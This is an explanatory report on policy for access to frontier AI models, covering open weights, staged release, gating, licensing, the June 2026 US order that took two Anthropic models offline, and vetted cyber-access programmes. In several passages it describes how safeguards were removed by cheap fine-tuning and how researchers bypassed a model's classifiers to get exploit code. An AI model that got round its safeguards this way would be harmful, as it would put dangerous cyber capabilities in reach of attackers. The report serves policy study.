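# Restricting, gating, licensing or promoting frontier AI models: the policy options for access

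## What it means to restrict, gate, license or promote an AI model

Access policy for frontier AI models sets who may use them and on what terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at its release. "General-purpose" means that the same model can translate a letter, analyse a spreadsheet and write a computer program, so its developer cannot predict everything that people will do with it. Developers have made most access decisions so far, but governments now make some too.

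Access policy mainly concerns who may obtain a given AI capability, which is a separate decision from how capable a system may become. Public debate often frames the choice as "open" versus "closed" AI. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) objects that this framing conflates the two decisions.

### Hosted access and open weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the software that runs it. A developer can offer hosted access, keeping the file on its own servers and letting people send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model. If the developer publishes the file instead, anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter the model. A model published this way is called open-weight, even if the developer keeps the training data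 and code private.

The two arrangements differ first in monitoring. A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious use, limit the number of requests and investigate abuse. A developer that has published the weights does not, by default, see how people use them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes, however, that some cloud companies run open models for their customers, know which models they are running, and could help with monitoring.

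A host can cut off a user or withdraw the whole model, but nobody can revoke copies already on other people's machines. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer also cannot make users install a corrected version of a model they have downloaded, and that a malicious user has good reason to keep the faulty one.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also modify it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples, and can remove its safeguards that way. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers removed the protections of a closed model through the fine-tuning service that its provider sold, but a provider can detect and stop that kind of attack.

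These properties also give open weights most of their benefits. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' data to another company, a researcher can repeat an experiment on a model that no one will retire, and a small firm can adapt a model to a language that the large developers neglect.

### The options and who can use them

Five options recur in the policy debate. Developers and governments often combine them.

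| Option | Meaning | A plain example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Barring a group of users from a model, or a model from a market | A ministry forbids its staff to use a foreign chatbot | The developer; its home government; a foreign government, within its own market |
| Gating | Giving a model, or its riskiest capabilities, only to vetted users | A company lets only approved security firms use a model that finds software flaws | The developer, by choice or because its home government requires it |
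| Staged release | Widening access in planned steps, with time between them for testing or defence | A developer publishes a small version first and the full one months later | The developer, by choice or because its home government requires it |
| Licensing | A rule that nobody may develop, release or export a model without an authority's permission | A regulator must approve a chatbot before the public can use it | The home government; a foreign government, for models on sale in its market |
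| Promotion | Public support for preferred models or developers: money, computing power, finance, purchasing, diplomacy | A state pays for the computing time of a domestic laboratory | Any government |

As a policy option, licensing means permission from a public authority. The word "licence" also refers to the terms of use that developers attach to the models they publish, which a downloader accepts.

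"Restricting the leading model" is also ambiguous. A state may limit its own developers' best model, as with the June 2026 order that took offline Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. The government then has jurisdiction over the company and can order it to switch off a hosted model. The commercial cost falls at home, because foreign rivals stay on sale. A state may instead limit a foreign competitor's model, as proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models aim to do. It can then forbid companies in its own market to use or host the model, but it cannot command the developer or, if the weights are public, remove the copies. Domestic users lose access to a product, while domestic developers face less competition.

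### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Much of this vocabulary goes back to 2019. On 14 February 2019 the American laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening coherently for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that the laboratory feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, was not sure that it was right, and conceded that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to gain time by limiting how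 many organisations could publish such a model at first.

Academic specialists in language processing mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019) recorded their complaints a day later in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

In May 2019, MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called "staged release". It published four versions that year, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. (It had at first counted the two smallest at 117 and 345 million.) According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the intervals allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models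 grew. Outside partners received the larger versions early so they could study them. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, what demand there was for good uses, what misuse had been found, and how soon others might publish something similar. It released the 355-million version partly because it judged that many actors could already train a similar model. In August, its plan to release the largest version could still change because of a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version.

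When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by Cornell University researchers, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last increase in size seemed to add little. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI thought too low for the detector to be used on its own. OpenAI also acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release, and other developers had released larger models than GPT-2 since August. It completed the staged release anyway, to give other developers a test case of the whole process.

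It is hard to say whether staging prevented any harm. The absence of misuse is equally consistent with the view that the delay gave people time to prepare and with the critics' view that there was little to prepare for. Staged release continued after the dispute, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

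### From publishing less to controlling use

At each stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI still published a file it could not take back. Limiting the model's size was also a crude control, because a smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) concluded from such cases that a developer cannot separate good uses from bad by choosing which pieces of information to publish. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output and published everything except the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it at all or found the missing code elsewhere and had the complete chatbot.

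His alternative is structured access, which lets people use the model as a tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. One set of controls governs who may use the model, for what purpose and how often. Another prevents users from getting around those controls by modifying or reproducing the model. OpenAI's GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was an early case. The company kept it on servers, approved users and applications, and sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it forbade (such as spam) and those it judged case by case. It could change these rules later, which it could not have done if it had released the model as a file.

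One objection to structured access is that it gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He added that open publication lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. The second point is fair, but the first depends on an outside body taking up the role, and until one does, the developer decides alone.

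*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks release practices on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open (with training data and code included). More open release makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system but harder for the developer to control risk, while more closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies. Developers can gate access at several levels, but gating works much better for a model kept on a server than for a downloadable one, since people who receive the file can pass it on. Staged release can also be fragile. In 2022, the weights of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, leaked 12 days after the company opened a hosted version.

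Seger and colleagues held that open publication had done more good than harm so far, and did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish. They argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too dangerous, "at least initially", because help with biological weapons or with attacks on critical infrastructure could outweigh the benefits. For those models they proposed staged release, research access through an API, and gated downloads, in which the developer vets each recipient, keeps a record and puts a unique fingerprint on each copy of the weights. They acknowledged that a developer choosing who gets access may favour friendly researchers or commercial allies, so they suggested that a body representing several interests should mediate. They also named licensing among the ways a government could enforce safety measures. A regulator can act before an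 irreversible publication, whereas a court can award damages only after the harm. The drawbacks are higher compliance costs and the danger that companies capture the regulator.

### Marginal risk

An argument about whether a model is dangerous can go on for a long time if nobody asks "compared with what?". Kapoor and colleagues made that comparison the centre of their analysis. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, web search or other tools. To estimate it, an analyst

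1. names the threat and the likely attackers,
2. describes the risk that exists without the open model,
3. describes the defences that exist already,
4. looks for evidence of added risk,
5. asks how easily new defences could meet it, and
6. states the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two examples. The marginal risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image generators had made these far easier to create and defence looked hard. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too.

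Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release and cannot cover dangers that no one has yet thought of. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still lack the method's systematic comparison of a model with the available alternatives.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

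The low estimate for software flaws rested on three explicit assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using those tools to update their security practices, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026, not all of these assumptions were safe. Developers had models that could both find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted users. Maintainers and intruders both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so a provider cannot easily tell from a request which of them is asking. Refusing both leaves flaws unrepaired, while serving both helps intruders. Many providers and officials would instead like a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does.

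Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to similar capabilities. A state agency or a criminal group may steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program often has no such route, so a restriction aimed at attackers can delay the volunteer for longer than it delays them. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because publication also equips the many unskilled attackers who would never have found a substitute.

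An access decision can therefore be strict and still fail to achieve its purpose, and five questions help to judge one. The first is who decides. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies to developers, who act fast but without independent verification, and to regulators, who have authority but move slowly and use coarse thresholds. The second is what evidence the decision rests on, which may be the developer's own tests, those of a government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), or only the amount of computing used to train the model. The third is who gets access, and whether a small hospital or a volunteer programmer can qualify as well as a large company. The fourth is what check exists on the people who decide, such as a published reason, an appeal or an expiry date. The fifth is what happens to competitors,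 at home and abroad, while the model is unavailable.

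## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The licence requirement lasted eighteen days. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product, as opposed to hardware, off the market.

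### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 had strong protections against misuse, especially in cybersecurity, and was available to anyone. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Some accounts of the June order confuse Mythos 5 with Claude Mythos Preview, a different model that vetted users had received in April.

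Fable 5's safeguards relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. The company had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to a wire report in the Miami Herald.

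Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around the safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the research. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

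Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quoted a copy obtained by Bloomberg. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination, or to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain the danger. Anthropic disabled both models that evening and kept older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running.

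The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks's account, as reported by Tom's Hardware, Amodei refused and the administration then acted "reluctantly". Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Both accounts could be true, since officials can ask a company to withdraw a product without showing it the evidence.

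### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June and went through Amazon's report with them over the following two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. Anthropic said that researchers from CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic reports its view correctly, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order.

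On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies named in an annex, and to their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could approve its users by name, which it could not do for a public product like Fable 5.

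On 30 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks in them, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Mythos 5 remained gated. Anthropic restored it to the American organisations approved on 26 June and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. The licence requirement was gone, so this limit depended on an understanding between the company and the administration. Anthropic also promised to give designated government bodies expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for testing them.

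### The legal basis

American export controls limit which goods, software and technology a company may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Administration Regulations. For many items, BIS publishes a list that exporters can check. It can also send a single company a confidential "is-informed" letter to tell it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about its sales to China.

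Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The military-intelligence rule in the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

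The military-intelligence rule concerns named countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that concern. In a letter dated 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for such controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

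A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything at all. Sending the model's weights abroad would probably have counted as an export, but customers of a hosted model receive only its answers. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore depended on treating an answer from a hosted model as a release of the model itself.

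BIS had taken the opposite view for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

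Commerce would probably point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving access begins to resemble handing over the technology. The Harvard essay replies that a skilled engineer can also work backwards, with difficulty, from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The essay accepts that access to the weights themselves is probably a release. Commerce's legal position was thus strongest for the few foreign employees who worked directly with the weights and weakest for ordinary customers.

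No general rule has since adopted the June order's theory that access is an export. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation it had never enforced. The rescission also removed the listed export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new regulation addresses remote use of advanced chips by requiring a licence to ship them to certain data centres, which avoids the question of whether access is an export.

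### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any organisation incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time whether each user met this definition. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the country. Many customers had built the models into their own products and internal tools, so compliance would have required knowing the nationality of other companies' staff. Anthropic had little time and faced the threat of prosecution, so a complete shutdown was the only safe course.

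Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were the tool available. The reported request for a pause supports this, as does an official's remark to Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government's own systems were better protected, though neither proves it. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data, which might let it carry out a similar order more narrowly in future.

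### Who lost access and what it cost

Both American and foreign businesses lost access to the models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that their services could fail even if all their staff were American, and advised them to identify every tool that sent requests to either model.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Its complaint argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion was describing its own harm as a litigant, and Opus 4.8 was still available, so it had lost only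 the advantage of the newer model. Commerce removed the licence requirement a week after Legion sued.

The order also disrupted security work. UK AISI lost access to the models while evaluating them, and Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption. In an open letter of 14 June, a group of cybersecurity experts complained that the order had also taken the models away from American defenders. The order was meant to protect computer systems from attack, but for at least two weeks it denied a tool to people who repair those systems.

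The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70% and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals shuts out most of the engineers. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or lawful residents whom the ban does not cover. The laboratories would still have to separate colleagues who work on the same model by immigration status.

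The order also posed a commercial risk to Anthropic. The company, last valued at more than $900 billion, had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier, and it now had to explain to customers that its best product could become unavailable in an evening. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders, and they regard the timing as a response. The order could explain the advertising and perhaps the release date, but not the model itself, because a frontier model takes far longer than a day to train. Officials in several other countries took the shutdown as a reason to reduce their dependence on American AI.

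### The case for a fast brake

Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. If those safeguards fail badly, everyone with an account has access to capabilities close to those of Mythos 5.

Officials heard of a bypass within three days of the release and could not have known at once whether it was trivial or the first sign of a larger failure. A provider can turn a hosted model off on Friday and restore it later, but if officials had waited, an attack could have shut down a hospital or emptied bank accounts, and no one could have reversed that. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives an export lawyer's version of this reasoning, in which officials stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits afterwards.

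The government also had few alternatives. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review of new models before release. If Sacks's account is right, officials tried persuasion before compulsion. An official told Axios that the shutdown would give the government time to strengthen its own systems, which amounts to a defender-first window imposed after the public release. The restriction ended fairly quickly. A Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, cited the two weeks of work before the partial exemption as evidence that the department had acted diligently.

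Concern about China may also have played a part. Semafor reported that the US government thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern fits the military-intelligence rule better than a jailbreak does, because the rule is about who ends up with a technology. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick referred to the models' "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But removing a doubtful partner would address the concern without taking Fable 5 away from the public. The "Mythos" in Semafor's report may also be the April preview rather than Mythos 5.

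### Objections and replies

Critics dispute that the bypass revealed anything dangerous. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the reported bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but the experts behind the open letter agreed that other models can find vulnerabilities too.

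An administration official said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This justifies watching Mythos-class models more closely than others, but it does not show that the bypass gave anyone Mythos-class abilities, and Anthropic says it did not. The order makes most sense as a precaution against a wider failure that officials feared but had not seen. Such a precaution can be reasonable for a few days, but it becomes harder to defend as testing continues without revealing anything worse.

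The government had not published a test or a threshold either, so developers could not know in advance what would trigger an order. Anthropic said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer today. It argued that a standard under which one narrow jailbreak is enough to remove a model "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" that would teach companies not to cross the White House. Transformer agrees that governments should be able to stop dangerous releases, but it calls this the worst kind of licensing because it came after release and followed no agreed rule. Defenders of the order can reply that a threshold written in advance might have missed a danger that nobody foresaw. That would justify some discretion, but it would not justify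 withholding the reasons once the model was offline.

Anthropic had no ordinary way to contest the decision. It could apply for a licence, negotiate or go to court, and it negotiated. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, casts doubt on whether a company in Anthropic's position had much choice. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the two sides were in court over this.

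That dispute also raises the possibility of a political motive. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described personality clashes between the company and the administration that led officials to use "a blunt instrument" in haste. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that, short of a model nobody can jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude at Anthropic. No technical standard can measure attitude, so the remark is troubling if it reflects how officials decided. However, it comes from one anonymous source, and there is also evidence against a political motive. Commerce lifted the restriction after Anthropic made a specific technical change, and the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit the first release of its next model. Officials blamed Anthropic's conduct during the crisis, which one called "recklessness" in Fox Business'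 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The public evidence does not show which motive mattered most, and without stated reasons outsiders have little means of finding out.

### Safeguards for an emergency power

Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The twelve questions in the House members' letter indicate what such a process would have to contain, because most of them ask for something that the June order lacked. An emergency power over hosted models would need at least the following:

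1. **A published trigger.** The law should describe the kind of capability that justifies an order and require a comparison with models already in use. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they open up, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. Regulators could start from this scale, though they should not leave the regulated companies to write the final version.
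2. **Evidence for the developer.** Officials should show the company the technical basis of the order, in a classified setting if necessary. CAISI or another body with technical staff should confirm the finding within days.
3. **A recorded chance to fix the problem.** A written request with a deadline, even one of a few hours, would have prevented the dispute over whether Amodei refused to act.
4. **The narrowest workable scope.** Anthropic eventually solved the problem by blocking one type of request and sending it to an older model. An order to block all cybersecurity requests for a few days might have contained the risk while lawyers and accountants went on using Fable 5. Approved defenders and allied testing bodies could have kept access throughout.
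5. **An expiry date.** The order should lapse after a short fixed period unless officials renew it with reasons, and it should state what the developer must do to have it lifted.
6. **Independent review.** The developer, and customers with a serious loss, should be able to bring the order quickly before a court or tribunal that can see the classified evidence.
7. **Equal treatment and a report to Congress.** Officials should apply the same test to every developer's comparable models and explain afterwards what they found.

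These safeguards would slow a shutdown somewhat, but less than it may seem. Only the written request and the choice of scope have to come before the shutdown, and both can be done within hours. Technical confirmation, renewal and review can follow while the model is off. A legal basis that plainly covers hosted models would be harder to secure, but it is needed because a court may refuse to extend export law to them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, concluded the day after the shutdown that Congress should pass a governance framework for AI.

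## Access for vetted users only: Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak

Two months before the June order, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak. Both began as company decisions, but by July the White House was reportedly approving who could join (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026).

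A developer can restrict a whole model to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It can also sell a model to everyone with strong safeguards and loosen them for vetted users, as OpenAI does and as Anthropic began doing in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This second approach lets an accountant or a translator use the new model, but the public's protection depends on how well the safeguards hold.

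### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared its new model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to simulate attacks on their own systems.

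Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public, and at first it withheld most of what the model found. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but it lets the company prove later that it already had the details. The flaws it did describe included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line of FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the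 flaw.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from the seller and its partners, and Anthropic gave no total for how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had fixed.

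Anthropic published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. People, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. The model rarely reported a flaw that wasn't real, but it often rated the severity too high. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, and 75 of those had a patch.

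Some of that gap exists because the usual 90 days for a fix had not run out. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A joint report by three security organisations, quoted by CyberScoop, warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers could exploit flaws faster than anyone could patch them. A growing list of known, unpatched flaws is also dangerous because anyone who stole it would not need the model to find them.

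On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

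### Daybreak and the two versions of Astra

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026 with three levels of access to its GPT-5.5 models, CyberScoop reported. Daybreak's formal name is Trusted Access for Cyber. In August, OpenAI reorganised the vetted levels into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for people whose work includes attacking systems with the owner's permission. By late 2026, OpenAI described the levels as follows.

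| Level | Who can get it | Safeguards on GPT-6 Astra | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard | Reviewing and patching code |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations, after approval | Standard, with fewer refusals on some other models such as GPT-6 Sol | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, sorting reported flaws |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and other organisations | Fewer refusals, plus access to specialised cyber models | Penetration testing, developing exploits |

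For the riskiest requests, Blue hardly differs from standard access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often models complied with requests for things like chains of exploits or ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, complied with 95.0%. Blue removes the outer filters that screen requests but doesn't undo GPT-5.6 Sol's own training to refuse them, so OpenAI had to train a separate model to answer them.

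OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with two levels of access to the same model. The public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Defenders need these small programs, which show that a flaw can be exploited, to convince sceptical maintainers that a bug is serious, but attackers can develop them into working attacks.

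OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced abilities to a small group of testers, whom it declined to name (Fortune, 2026). It planned to extend these abilities to Blue members afterwards, but by late 2026 it was still working on this, and only Red members had the less restricted Astra. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions, so independent researchers generally have the same Astra as everybody else.

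### How a gate works and how it fails

A developer first has to decide whether to restrict access to a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data and inflated its score, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

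Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but underestimating a model's danger is the more serious error. This happens when testers give the model poor tools or too little time, and it usually becomes visible after release, when outsiders get the model to do something the developer thought it couldn't. Outside results also matter because a developer that designs and marks its own test has a commercial reason to prefer one answer.

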